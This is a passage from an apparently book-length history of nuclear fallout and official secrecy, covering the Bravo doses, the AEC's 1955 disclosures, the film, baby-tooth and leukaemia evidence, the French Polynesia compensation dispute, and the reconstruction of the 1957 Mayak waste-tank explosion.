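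dose = 5 × R1 × (t1^−0.2 − t2^−0.2)

In a hypothetical case, a village lies where the one-hour rate would be 100 roentgens an hour. The fallout arrives after 3 hours, and boats evacuate the villagers after 51 hours. Since 3^−0.2 is about 0.803 and 51^−0.2 is about 0.455, the dose outdoors is 5 × 100 × (0.803 − 0.455), or about 174 roentgens. That is enough to make some people vomit, but well below the 400 or so that would kill about half of those exposed.

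The villagers get about half of this dose in the first seven hours. If the boats came a day earlier, the total would still be about 143 roentgens. A deep cellar would help far more, because the Commission estimated that an ordinary house's basement cut radiation to about a tenth. People therefore needed to know about fallout before it arrived, or at least as soon as they saw it.

The rule can also be used to estimate earlier radioactivity from a later measurement. If nobody had washed it, a deck measured at Yaizu thirteen days after the explosion would have been about 260 times as radioactive three hours after the blast. But the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew had hosed their deck, and isotopes such as uranium-237 decay at their own rates, so such calculations are only approximate. Eisenbud noted estimates that the crew had received around 70 roentgens but thought the true dose could be many times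 higher, and later research put it at 290.

### The February 1955 statement

The Commission published its own account on 15 February 1955. Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, described a cigar-shaped area of contamination about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. In about 7,000 square miles of it, survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. Measurements from 25 points on five atolls, supplemented by calculation, produced these doses for somebody who stayed outdoors for the first 36 hours:

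| Distance from the explosion | Dose in 36 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 miles, inside Bikini Atoll | 5,000 roentgens (estimated) |
| 100 miles, north-western Rongelap | 2,300 |
| 110 miles, Rongelap | 2,000 |
| 125 miles, Rongelap | 1,000 |
| about 115 miles, farther south on Rongelap | 150 |
| 160 miles | 500 (estimated) |
| 190 miles | 300 (estimated) |

The people of Rongelap lived in the south of the atoll. If they had lived at its north-western end, most of them would probably have received a fatal dose before the ships came.

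Officials had suspected outsiders of exaggerating, but Lapp's figure of 4,000 square miles was lower than their own. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Lapp counted places where everyone would receive a serious or lethal dose in a day, while the Commission allowed 36 hours and included the outer fringe, where 5 to 10 per cent of people might have died. The official maps may also have shown too small an area. Wellerstein reports that Kunkle and Ristvet consider the best-known map of Bravo's fallout incorrect, and that three other government reconstructions extend the fallout by another 50 to 100 miles.

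Strauss's statement usefully explained why explosions near the ground produce so much local fallout, and recommended shelter, washing and changing clothes. But it did not reveal the uranium around the fusion stage, so readers could not learn from it why this bomb was so dirty. Strauss also blamed an unexpected change in the wind for carrying fallout away from the instruments, although the National Security Archive concludes from Kunkle and Ristvet's work that the force of the explosion brought the fallout down nearby.

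The Commission was more reassuring about its own tests than about enemy bombs. It claimed that it had confined the Nevada hazard to the test site, and that the highest dose in any community outside was less than a third of what its workers were allowed to receive in a year. That comparison may have been fair for radiation from the ground, but it left out contaminated milk, which Knapp would study in the 1960s. Strauss said no data showed radioactivity building up to dangerous levels anywhere outside the testing areas. The Japanese expedition had already found that isotopes became more concentrated up the food chain, though it was debatable whether the levels were dangerous.

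### Why the figures took a year

The strongest complaint about the delay came from inside the government. McCool (1955), the Commission's secretary, circulated letters that Val Peterson, head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, had written to Strauss. Peterson wrote that officials had held the data for nearly a year and told Americans nothing about the scale of the problem. State and city planners had to rely on newspapers, some of which implied that radiation was survivable at 80 miles while others predicted deaths hundreds of miles away.

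Peterson's letters also make Strauss look better than his press conference does. They refer to his efforts to release the data and his sympathy with Peterson's aims, and suggest that other people in the government had stopped him. Those people seem to have worried mainly about the effect abroad. Peterson offered to send a quiet bulletin to local officials instead of making a dramatic announcement. The Commission's staff had already approved the contents, and he asked only for permission to declassify them. The letters don't mention any risk of revealing the bomb's design, although officials might have discussed that elsewhere.

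Some officials did worry about revealing the design. In July 1956, during another series of tests, they debated whether to announce that they had developed bombs with less fallout. Strauss's *Release of Redwing Statements* (1956) records that Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission, wanted to be sure the wording would not help other powers deduce the "composition or geometry" of the weapons. Libby was right to be careful, because after Strauss made the announcement, Time's *Measured Fall-Out* reported that nuclear experts were already guessing how the designers had changed the bombs.

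Rotblat's work partly supports Libby's concern. Rotblat, an outsider, had used the isotopes in the ash and their total quantity to infer that a layer of uranium surrounded a fusion stage. A foreign designer would have found that valuable, but would still not have known the dimensions of the parts or how the fission bomb set off the fusion fuel, which were much harder to work out.

Secrecy also did little to protect the information in the fallout, because a foreign government with aircraft and good chemists could collect debris, as the United States did after the first Soviet test. The figures that civil defence planners needed were less revealing than the isotopes, but they were not harmless, because a complete map of the fallout would help a physicist estimate how much of the yield came from fission.

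The doctors' request is easier to judge, because officials could have given them a list of the common fission products, including strontium-90, and left out uranium-237. Any fission bomb would have produced nearly the same products. By 23 March 1954 the American embassy in Tokyo was reporting that sensitive fallout data had reached the Japanese newspapers, so continuing to refuse the doctors protected very little.

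## Measuring fallout from film, teeth, death records and weather data

The Japanese chemists could analyse Bravo's ash because a boat had carried it back to Japan. Most fallout fell where nobody collected it, but it left traces in things the testers did not control. A film company found it in cardboard, and a citizens' committee found it in children's teeth. A geneticist used published records of leukaemia to estimate the harm, and researchers have since used old weather observations to work out where the fallout went.

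### Spots on X-ray film

In the summer of 1945, Eastman Kodak's customers began complaining of spots on their X-ray film. According to Newser's *Kodak Was Baffled by Damaged Film. The Truth Lay Far, Far Away*, Kodak physicist Julian Webb traced the damage to strawboard, a stiff cardboard used in the packaging, from a mill on the Wabash River in Indiana. The mill had made one contaminated run on 6 August, three weeks after the Trinity test.

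Webb found that the spots gave off only beta particles (fast electrons) and that their radiation fell by half in about a month. Both facts fitted cerium-141, a product of fission. Radium had spoiled Kodak's film before, but it gives off alpha particles, and Webb found none. The same contamination then turned up in strawboard from a mill in Iowa. ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* explains that fallout had got into the river water that the Indiana mill, more than 1,000 miles from the explosion, used to make pulp.

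Film detects radiation well because exposure builds up for as long as the source touches it, so even a weak speck will show after a couple of weeks. But Webb could not work out from the spots how much fallout had landed on Indiana or what dose anyone there had received. He had evidence from two mills, and only because they happened to supply a film manufacturer.

Webb published his findings in 1949. ORAU attributes the delay to the sensitivity of the information, though a consultant at Los Alamos had written to Webb in 1947 asking for details. Outsiders had to guess at the cause of the film damage, and Time reported that when Chauncey Suits of General Electric publicly suggested that bomb fallout was affecting film at a Kodak plant, Kodak replied that it had once had some trouble with radium.

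Kodak also put air samplers in its ventilation intakes before testing began in Nevada. In early 1951 radioactive snow fell on Rochester, New York, where the company had its main plant, and the film industry complained to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission agreed to give manufacturers advance notice of tests and forecasts of where the fallout might go. Residents near the test site were told in a handbill dated 11 January 1951 that test times would not be publicly announced and that they should expect no danger outside the bombing range. Later in the decade, the Commission advised them in a booklet not to worry about fallout. Film manufacturers could use the forecasts to protect their stock, but parents in Utah were given no reason to stop buying local milk. Officials probably treated Kodak better because it had its own instruments and could have sued over measurable losses.

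### Baby teeth in St. Louis

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists collect milk teeth in many countries to measure how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. A milk tooth forms around birth and in the first months of life, and its mineral changes little afterwards. A tooth that falls out at six or seven therefore records the child's diet as a baby and the mother's during pregnancy.

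The Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis, the citizens' group that later estimated thyroid doses in Utah, started its Baby Tooth Survey that December. The survey's booklet urged people to act at once because the teeth children were losing were "an irreplaceable source of scientific information". Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the collection. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and children who sent in a tooth got a badge saying they had given it to science. Washington University, whose dental school analysed the teeth, says the survey collected almost 15,000 in its first year and almost 300,000 by the time it ended in 1970.

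The survey was independent of the weapons testers but not of the government. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the Public Health Service awarded it several large grants in 1959. The laboratory was not working until 1961. It shielded its radiation counter with steel from the hull of a First World War battleship because steel made after 1945 often contained traces of fallout.

That November, Reiss published *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* in *Science*, reporting on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. The most important finding was that teeth and bones that grew in the same surroundings contained strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so scientists could estimate the strontium-90 in a living child's skeleton from a shed baby tooth.

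Strontium-90 levels in children's teeth rose steeply as testing went on. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as one born in 1950. Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in 1963 in support of the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He could not have used the fiftyfold figure, because children born in 1963 would not start losing their teeth until about 1969.

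Besides this delay, the method had another weakness in that the survey measured what children had absorbed but not whether it made them ill. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* describes how a Washington University biologist, looking for storage space, found about 100,000 teeth that the survey had never used. The university gave them to a private research group, which saw a chance to follow up on the donors' health.

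The Commission had been measuring strontium-90 in people since 1953 under the name Project Sunshine, using bones it collected under cover stories. Secrecy made them hard to collect. According to a transcript ACHRE later found, Willard Libby complained at a meeting in January 1955 that the project had almost run out of human samples, especially from the young, and said that anyone who knew how to do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country.

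Some of the project's results did reach the public. In early 1957, before Kalckar made his proposal, scientists at Columbia University reported in *Science* on strontium-90 in several hundred human bones. Researchers could get results sooner from bones than from teeth, since they did not have to wait for a child to turn six. But the project could not ask families for help without telling them what it was for. The St. Louis volunteers could ask openly, and they collected far more samples from children than Libby had ever had.

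### Lewis's estimate from leukaemia records

Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, tried to estimate how many people fallout would kill, which neither film nor teeth could show. His May 1957 paper in *Science* used figures that other researchers had already published on four groups with unusually high rates of leukaemia: survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, patients treated with X-rays for a spinal disease, children irradiated for an enlarged thymus gland, and radiologists.

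For each group, Lewis divided the extra leukaemia cases by the estimated dose and got similar results, about one or two extra cases a year for every million people who had each received one rad. He then assumed that the risk was proportional to the dose, so a hundredth of the dose would carry a hundredth of the risk.

Natural radiation provides a rough check. A person who receives a tenth of a rad a year has accumulated four rads by the age of forty. At two cases a year per million people per rad, a million such people would have eight cases a year. Leukaemia killed about 65 in every million Americans a year at the time, so natural radiation would account for about an eighth of the deaths. Lewis's own estimate was 10 to 20 per cent. He also calculated that if strontium-90 in people's bones reached and stayed at a tenth of the permissible limit, leukaemia would increase by about 5 to 10 per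 cent.

His critics, several of whom worked in the Commission's laboratories, disputed the straight line. Austin Brues of Argonne argued in 1958 that the evidence did not rule out a threshold, a dose below which radiation causes no leukaemia. Most of the people in Lewis's groups had received far higher doses than the average American was getting from fallout. If the threshold was, say, 20 rads, worldwide fallout would cause no leukaemia, but if Lewis was right, it would cause some in every country.

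More openness could not have settled whether there is a safe threshold. If a million people each received one extra rad, Lewis's estimate implies two more leukemia cases a year on top of about 65, but chance alone makes the number vary by about eight from year to year. To detect the increase, researchers would have had to follow many millions of people for years and know their doses. Radiation protection agencies now generally assume that there is no safe threshold, partly as a precaution.

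Lewis's dose estimates were also uncertain, particularly for the radiologists, who had kept few records of their exposure. He needed nobody's permission, but he depended on official research, because the Atomic Energy Commission had paid for the study of the Japanese survivors. If it had classified those results as it had classified the plutonium reports, he would have lost one of his best groups.

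### French Polynesia and the threshold for compensation

France exploded nuclear bombs in the air above two Pacific atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa, between 1966 and 1974. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2021) counts 41 tests, while a recent French Senate report counts 46. Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear scientist then at Princeton University, used several hundred documents that France had declassified in 2013, many of them with measurements from the time, and a historical archive of winds and rain. He fed the weather data into HYSPLIT, a model from the US weather agency that simulates the release of millions of particles from a bomb's cloud and tracks them until they settle or rain brings them down.

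Since 2010, people with certain cancers who were in French Polynesia during the tests have been able to claim compensation. Officials rejected 97 per cent of claims up to 2017. They then began using a threshold of one millisievert in a year, which is less than most people receive from natural sources. They relied on dose estimates made by the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) in 2006 to decide who had reached the threshold.

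The compensation committee maintained that international experts had validated these estimates, but the experts, working through the IAEA, had reviewed only the method. They had explained that they assumed all the CEA's data and calculations were correct, and they had not seen the original records.

Philippe and his colleagues examined records of the first test, on 2 July 1966. Fallout reached the Gambier Islands in less than eleven hours. Officials had evacuated a visiting government minister but did not warn the islanders. One official on site suggested that it might be necessary to understate the doses to keep the population's trust. For its maximum estimate, the CEA assumed that people drank from the main village's stream, but many households drank rainwater from their roofs that was about 20 times more radioactive. Philippe's team corrected for this and raised the estimate of radiation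 from the ground, which increased the maximum dose for a small child from 9.4 to 24.6 millisieverts.

A test called Centaure, on 17 July 1974, had the largest effect on the number of eligible people. Its cloud rose to 5,200 metres instead of the predicted 8,500, and the wind carried it straight to Tahiti in about two days. The CEA counted only one day of fallout at the island's monitoring station, although more fell afterwards. It also apparently relied on a bad copy of a map. The 1974 original showed that the ground around Papeete, the capital, had received up to 0.3 times as much radioactivity as the station, but later official copies gave 0.2, and the CEA used 0.13. Together, the one-day count and the lower map figure made some of the CEA's dose estimates there about three times too low.

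Philippe and colleagues concluded that roughly 110,000 people, about 90 per cent of the population, might have received more than one millisievert. The official figures implied about 11,000.

The revised estimate for an adult in Papeete was 0.94 millisieverts, slightly below the threshold, though the upper end of the uncertainty range, 1.10, was above it. For children aged one or two, the estimate was 2.03. On the other islands the Centaure cloud reached, nobody had measured the food, and the researchers wrote only that they could not rule out doses above the threshold. Because the weather model predicted only about a tenth of the radioactivity that the Tahiti station had recorded, they used the model mainly to trace the cloud's path and the declassified measurements to estimate the doses.

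### The French response

President Emmanuel Macron visited Tahiti in July 2021, a few months after the study appeared, and acknowledged that France owed French Polynesia a debt. He did not apologize, but he promised to open more archives. The CEA published a booklet defending its work. An official commission that was supposed to review the consequences of the tests twice a year did not meet between February 2021 and April 2025, according to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale.

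A parliamentary inquiry reported in June 2025, after debating and voting on its report behind closed doors. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (Buffet, 2026), a Senate committee report, summarizes its findings. The inquiry described the one-millisievert rule as a way to save money that unfairly excluded victims. It quoted an account of Centaure by Philippe and the journalist Tomas Statius, who argued that the army knew the cloud might reach Tahiti and put secrecy before the islanders' health. Since 1966, officials had also held stocks of iodine, which can protect the thyroid, but they had not given it to civilians for fear of arousing distrust.

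The medical evidence is weaker than the evidence of concealment. Buffet also cites a 2023 French study that used the declassified data to compare 395 people who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not. It found no clear link with the tests, though the low doses and some inconsistent results make this finding hard to interpret. The study estimated that between 0.6 and 7.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among people living there during the tests might be connected with the tests.

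On 1 December 2026, the French parliament passed a law abolishing the dose threshold for compensating nuclear test victims, as Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires : Le Parlement élargit l'indemnisation des victimes* (2026) reported. Anyone with a listed disease who meets the conditions on time and place will qualify, and the state will not be able to argue that the dose was too low. Both chambers had approved earlier versions unanimously, but LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) describes a last attempt by the government to rewrite the bill. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, objected that France would be compensating people for risks they had never faced, and put the cost at 2.3 billion euros or more. The Senate had expected about 350 million euros for past cases and a little over 100 million a year for new ones.

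Vautrin is right that the law will cover some people whom the tests did not harm, but the old rule did too, because nobody can tell which cancers came from fallout. If Philippe and colleagues are even roughly right about the doses, 90 per cent of the population may have passed the threshold, so it did not separate the exposed from the unexposed very well.

### Trinity and Nevada

In 2023 the European weather centre extended its detailed reconstruction of past weather back to 1940, which covers every American atmospheric nuclear test. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2023) used it to trace fallout from Trinity and 93 Nevada tests for ten days after each explosion, on a grid of squares about 10 kilometres wide.

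The researchers found that Trinity's fallout reached 46 of the 48 states at the time, all but Washington and Oregon. To test how much this result depended on the sparse weather records from 1945, they ran the model ten more times with slightly different weather. Six runs gave 46 states and four gave 45. The plume passed over Indiana and Iowa, where Webb's two mills had been making strawboard.

The Nevada results were easier to check, because the National Cancer Institute had already estimated how much iodine-131 fell on each county. For bombs on towers, 97 per cent of the new estimates were within a factor of ten of the Institute's, and 59 per cent within a factor of two. For bombs that exploded high in the air, the first estimates were about forty times too low on average. The researchers then assumed a wider range of particle sizes and chose the range that best matched the Institute's figures.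 The two sets then agreed well, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had adjusted the model to match. The Institute's own figures were also partly interpolated from measurements at 40 to 95 monitoring stations.

The maps show radioactivity on the ground, not the doses people received, so fallout reaching 46 states does not mean that people in all of them were endangered. Estimating doses would require working out what people ate, drank and breathed, as Knapp had tried to do for milk in Utah. In July 2025 Congress extended compensation to people who had lived in New Mexico at the time of the Trinity test, whom the 1990 law had left out.

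### Why some results took decades

Webb published four years after Trinity, and could have done so sooner. Reiss's paper came out three years after Kalckar's proposal. Lewis had to wait for leukaemia to appear in people exposed years earlier and for other researchers to count the cases, but he needed no secret records. By contrast, the people of Tahiti waited 47 years for an independent estimate of their doses from Centaure. France kept the measurements secret for most of that time, and released them only after victims' groups had gone to court.

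Secrecy only partly explains why the fallout map came out in 2023, 78 years after Trinity. The US government had published the yields and cloud heights decades earlier, but Philippe and colleagues also needed a reconstruction of the weather and a computer that could supply about two years of processor time. They still could not find out which nuclear material each bomb had contained, so they assumed plutonium for all of them. They calculated that a wrong guess would change the amounts of the isotopes they studied by less than about 10 per cent.

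## The Mayak plant and the reconstruction of the 1957 accident

Anyone with the right instruments could look for American fallout in film or baby teeth, but hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union could do the same at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Ural Mountains. A tank of radioactive waste exploded there in 1957, and the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. More than ten years earlier, Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist, had worked out roughly what happened from scientific papers about fish, deer and trees. American nuclear laboratories disagreed about whether he was right. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been collecting reports of an accident since 1958 but mostly stayed out of the argument.

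### A secret plant on a small river

Mayak stood on the south shore of Lake Kyzyltash, about 15 kilometres east of the town of Kyshtym. Its workers lived in a closed city called Chelyabinsk-40. Soviet officials usually named secret sites this way, combining the name of the nearest large city with a number. Public maps did not show Chelyabinsk-40, so outsiders named the accident after Kyshtym. Construction began in 1947, and the plant supplied the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb two years later. According to a history of the plant from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, prisoners did much of the work, including highly technical procedures.

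From 1949 to 1956 the plant emptied liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from and fished in. The usual estimate is about 2.7 million curies, most of it released in 1950 and 1951. Hanford also returned used cooling water to a river, the Columbia. But Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a Los Alamos report, calculated that the Techa carried only 95 to 130 cubic feet of water a second, about a thousandth of the Columbia's flow. The same amount of waste was therefore far more concentrated in the Techa and stayed in contact with the banks longer.

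Officials eventually banned people from using the river and moved several thousand of them out of around 20 villages. They could not explain what was in the water without revealing what the plant made. Soran and Stillman sympathized with this problem and asked how anyone could have told "illiterate farmers" that clear water was dangerous. But villagers could have stopped drinking from the river without understanding fission if they had been given a warning and another source of water. Many had been using the river for years by the time the ban came.

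### The explosion of tank 14

In 1953 the plant built underground steel tanks, partly because officials wanted to recover the plutonium left in the waste. *Soviet nuclear disasters*, an essay on the accident, quotes a 2017 paper by A. V. Akleyev and colleagues, who had access to Soviet records. Each full tank held 70 to 80 tons of waste, mainly nitrate salts. Radioactive decay kept heating the waste, so the tanks needed constant cooling water. In tank 14 the temperature controls failed and too little water got through. The liquid evaporated and the dry salts reached 330 to 350 degrees Celsius. The salts exploded at 4.20 p.m. on 29 September 1957.

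James Mahaffey, whose book on nuclear accidents the essay also quotes, gives a less flattering explanation. He writes that a cooling pipe broke in 1956 and that the engineers turned off the water because digging up the tank would have been too much work. He also writes that the tank contained acetates, which would have served as fuel for the nitrates. The two accounts differ on how the cooling failed but agree that the explosion was chemical, not a nuclear chain reaction.

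The tank contained about 20 million curies. Nine-tenths of this fell within five kilometres, mostly as coarse particles. The wind carried the remaining 2 million curies north-north-east over farms and villages.

About a week later, soldiers and officials began evacuating people. They moved roughly 10,000 over the next two years and, according to Sky History's *Kyshtym disaster*, did not tell them exactly why. *Kyshtym disaster* (2020), an online article, lists waits of one to two weeks for the 160 people of Kirpichiki and 670 days for the 441 people of Tygish. The people of Tygish therefore had time to grow another year's food on contaminated land.

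Local doctors were badly prepared. Stalin and his successor Nikita Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet research on radiation and heredity had suffered. Medvedev (1976) wrote in *Two decades of dissidence* that no laboratory in the country could routinely check patients' chromosomes for damage, and that doctors did not know how to measure patients' radiation doses. Secrecy made things worse, because doctors who did not know which isotopes had escaped could hardly tell what to look for.

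Soran and Stillman reproduce one former resident's memory of a hospital in Chelyabinsk where staff kept people with peeling skin in a separate wing and let nobody talk to them. She understood that they had come from an explosion, but her memory is weak evidence for the 1957 accident because a friend had told her the explosion happened in April 1960.

The later medical findings are less alarming than the early rumours. Akleyev's group attributed about 27 of 1,426 solid cancers among people in the contaminated area to radiation from the accident, and found no increase in deaths from leukaemia over 30 years. But radiation accounted for more than 17 per cent of cancers in the groups with the highest doses, who had the most to gain from leaving early.

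### What Medvedev noticed in the ecology papers

Medvedev unintentionally revealed a secret in a November 1976 *New Scientist* article about dissident scientists. He mentioned the explosion to explain why Soviet physicists had turned against Khrushchev's support for Lysenko. He wrote that buried reactor waste had overheated in 1958 and erupted "like a violent volcano", affecting tens of thousands of people and killing hundreds.

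A few days later a reporter asked Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, about the story. Hill called it "rubbish" and "a figment of the imagination", and newspapers in many countries quoted him. Medvedev replied with a book, *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*. Patterson's (1979) review of it says Hill's response dumbfounded Medvedev, who had assumed Western experts already knew. The physicist Edward Teller and Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, later challenged Medvedev to produce concrete evidence, but he was an exile who had lost his citizenship and could not go back to collect any.

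Medvedev knew where to look. In 1958 one of his former professors had invited him to work at a secret installation that was studying the effects of radioactivity in the accident region. He turned the job down because it came with a ban on publishing, but he knew the names of some of the scientists who took such jobs. Those names disappeared from the scientific journals until the late 1960s, when censorship relaxed and the scientists could publish their results as long as they disguised the source of the contamination. Their papers described land and lakes as having been contaminated "experimentally" and rarely gave a location.

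Medvedev had only other people's descriptions of contaminated plants and animals, whereas Japanese chemists had been able to study the Bravo bomb's ash directly. He therefore checked whether the descriptions were consistent with an experiment.

They were not, partly because the experiments would have been too big. In one study, scientists had collected 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely, and the scientists could not have taken every deer in the area without ending their own research. If a forest had two deer per square kilometre and researchers shot one in ten, they would need about 105 square kilometres to get 21. The fish studies also needed a large area, since only a fairly large lake can sustain repeated netting of big predatory fish. The lakes in the papers covered between about 4.5 and 20 square kilometres.

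The amounts of radioactivity were also too large for an experiment. Some soil contained up to 3.4 thousandths of a curie of strontium-90 per square metre. Spreading that much over a plot 100 metres on each side would take 34 curies, which is dangerous but possible. Contaminating 25 square kilometres, even at one thousandth of a curie per square metre, would take 25,000 curies. One of the supposed experiments had killed whole stands of mature trees, and the damage was worse on the windward side.

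To find the place, Medvedev compared the animals, plants and soils in the papers with what biologists had published about different parts of the Soviet Union. Few regions had all of the species, and the combination pointed to Chelyabinsk province, on the eastern side of the Urals. Censors could remove a lake's name, but removing the species would have made the paper useless. One paper also seems to have named the province.

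The dates came from the age of the contamination. Most of the studies on land used measurements from the mid-1960s onwards, when the strontium had been there for about 9 to 12 years. Counting back put the accident in the late 1950s, which agreed with Medvedev's memory of the job offer.

Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, gave an eyewitness account. He had driven from Chelyabinsk to Sverdlovsk in 1960 or 1961 and seen a road sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres. On both sides he saw chimneys without houses, but no people or animals. He was careful to separate what he had seen from local people's reports that an explosion near Kyshtym had killed or injured many people.

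### The check at Oak Ridge

Medvedev visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in late 1977. Several ecologists there, who had experience with contaminated land, decided to repeat his search. Stanley Auerbach explained their early results in a briefing on 24 May 1979, recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). They had found at least 115 relevant articles by then and later reviewed more than 150. They agreed with Medvedev about the region and thought the contamination was too widespread to be deliberate.

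The Oak Ridge group inferred more from the isotopes than Medvedev had. When uranium splits, it produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 in similar amounts, and the two decay at almost the same rate. Their ratio should therefore stay close to one to one for decades. In the Soviet papers, strontium-90 was often more than 100 times as abundant as caesium-137. Neither a damaged reactor nor fallout from a bomb would normally produce such a ratio.

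Auerbach concluded that something had removed the caesium before the release. A hot stage in the processing might have driven it off, since caesium becomes a vapour at around 400 degrees, or Soviet engineers might have extracted it to make radiation sources for preserving food. The commissioners kept returning to this point. When one asked why anybody would want to take the caesium out, Auerbach knew of no reason other than food irradiation. Almost forty years later, Akleyev's paper confirmed that the plant had extracted caesium-137 from the waste.

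Another isotope, cerium-144, showed how old the waste had been. Cerium-144 loses half its activity about every 285 days. Just after a short burst of fission, it is about 35 times as active as strontium-90. A year later it is about 14 times as active, and after five years it is less than half as active. A lake study had found that cerium dominated at the start, so the fission products were probably only one or two years old when they reached the water. That ruled out Medvedev's idea that the waste had been lying in the ground for many years.

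Auerbach's group also found a serious mistake in Medvedev's figures. Medvedev had estimated from one lake's contamination that the lake contained a billion curies of strontium-90. He assumed that it had no outlet and had collected the strontium from all the land around it. But water flowed out of the lake, and most of the strontium in the surrounding soil would not have reached it in ten years. A billion curies was more strontium than Hanford's waste tanks held after decades of production. The Oak Ridge estimate was a thousand to ten thousand times lower.

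At this stage Auerbach thought a release from a waste store was the most credible explanation, but he could not rule out a nuclear explosion, a reactor accident or a slow leak into the water. Before he began, Commissioner John Ahearne had asked whether he had seen intelligence files on the accident. Auerbach called it a very difficult question for him to address. He had certainly used the reports the CIA had already released.

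Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach published their full laboratory report, *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), that December. In a version published in *Science* the following July, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), they estimated that the contaminated zone held 100,000 to 1 million curies of strontium-90. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* quotes the group's other findings. An airborne release within 50 kilometres of the town of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958 had heavily contaminated at least 25 to 100 square kilometres, and the whole affected area might exceed 1,000 square kilometres. The researchers now considered a chemical explosion of plutonium waste the "most likely cause", but did not claim to have proved it.

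### The objections from Los Alamos

Other American specialists still did not believe it. W. Stratton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 1979 that an explosion in a waste tank was very unlikely, since engineers can calculate the heat that waste gives off and build reliable cooling. They suggested that fallout from Soviet bomb tests in the Arctic, more than 1,000 miles to the north, might explain the contamination. They also found it hard to believe that such a large accident could go almost undiscussed for twenty years. Their heat calculation was probably sound, but they assumed that the plant would keep its cooling system working and that Soviet secrecy would not hold.

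In January 1982 Soran and Stillman, also at Los Alamos, proposed another explanation. They accepted that land east of Kyshtym was contaminated and that officials had emptied villages there, but they blamed years of carelessness. In their view, dirty cooling water had poisoned the Techa valley, and fumes from a 150-metre smokestack had killed trees with acid rain. The plant might also have poured liquid waste into an open lake bed, and wind might have scattered the dust when the lake dried out. They thought officials had then burned the empty houses to stop people from coming back, which would explain Tumerman's chimneys.

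Much of this was reasonable, and the river had been contaminated for years before 1957. But acid rain does not explain strontium-90 in deer, and the river could explain contamination along its banks better than damage to the windward side of a forest. Soran and Stillman also relied heavily on unnamed informants whom readers could not question, whereas anyone with a good library could check the Oak Ridge papers.

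Their report came close to describing the real explosion, with the right kind of chemistry but in a lake instead of a tank. They suggested that ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent might have collected on the bottom of the drying lake and caused "a chemical explosion, not a nuclear explosion". Yet the abstract stated that they were "in complete disagreement" with Medvedev's claim of a waste accident.

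They had written the report at the request of the US Department of Energy, which was responsible for the waste tanks at Hanford, and they said openly that Medvedev's allegations affected the debate on American nuclear waste. Oak Ridge belonged to the same department, yet its ecologists had largely supported Medvedev, so the department's interests may not explain the disagreement. The two groups may have reached different conclusions because the weapons scientists started from how a tank ought to work and the ecologists from what they would expect to find in a lake.

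*Russian Kyshtym incident*, a 1982 item in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, rejected the acid-rain theory almost immediately, and an editor's note listed five competing explanations for the contamination.

### How the three accounts compare with the Soviet one

In June 1989 Boris Nikipelov told a news conference that a waste tank had exploded. He was a senior official in the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had also been in charge of the RBMK reactor's design. *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported the figures that he and the news agency Tass gave.

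| | Medvedev | Oak Ridge, 1980 | Los Alamos, 1982 | Soviet account, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1958, later 1957–58 | Winter of 1957–58 | Many years, no single event | September 1957 |
| Place | Near Blagoveshensk, later east of Kyshtym | Within 50 km of Kasli | Techa valley, east of Kyshtym | Near Kasli |
| Cause | Buried waste overheated by nuclear reactions | Probably a chemical explosion of waste | Careless discharges, acid rain and perhaps a waste pond | Chemical explosion in a waste tank |
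| Contaminated area | Probably over 2,600 sq km | Possibly over 1,000 sq km | A smaller area | A trail 105 km long and 8–9 km wide |
| Deaths | Hundreds | No estimate | Doubted that hundreds had died | None |

Medvedev was right on the most important point: stored waste had exploded and contaminated a large inhabited area. He was also right that officials had evacuated many people late. His first article named the wrong town, as a US energy official noticed in 1977, and he was wrong about nuclear reactions. His figure of a billion curies of strontium was about fifty times the radioactivity of everything in tank 14. No later evidence has confirmed the hundreds of deaths he reported. The Soviet claim that nobody was hurt is hard to accept on its own because it came from the ministry that had run the plant, but the Defense Threat Reduction Agency also found no immediate casualties.

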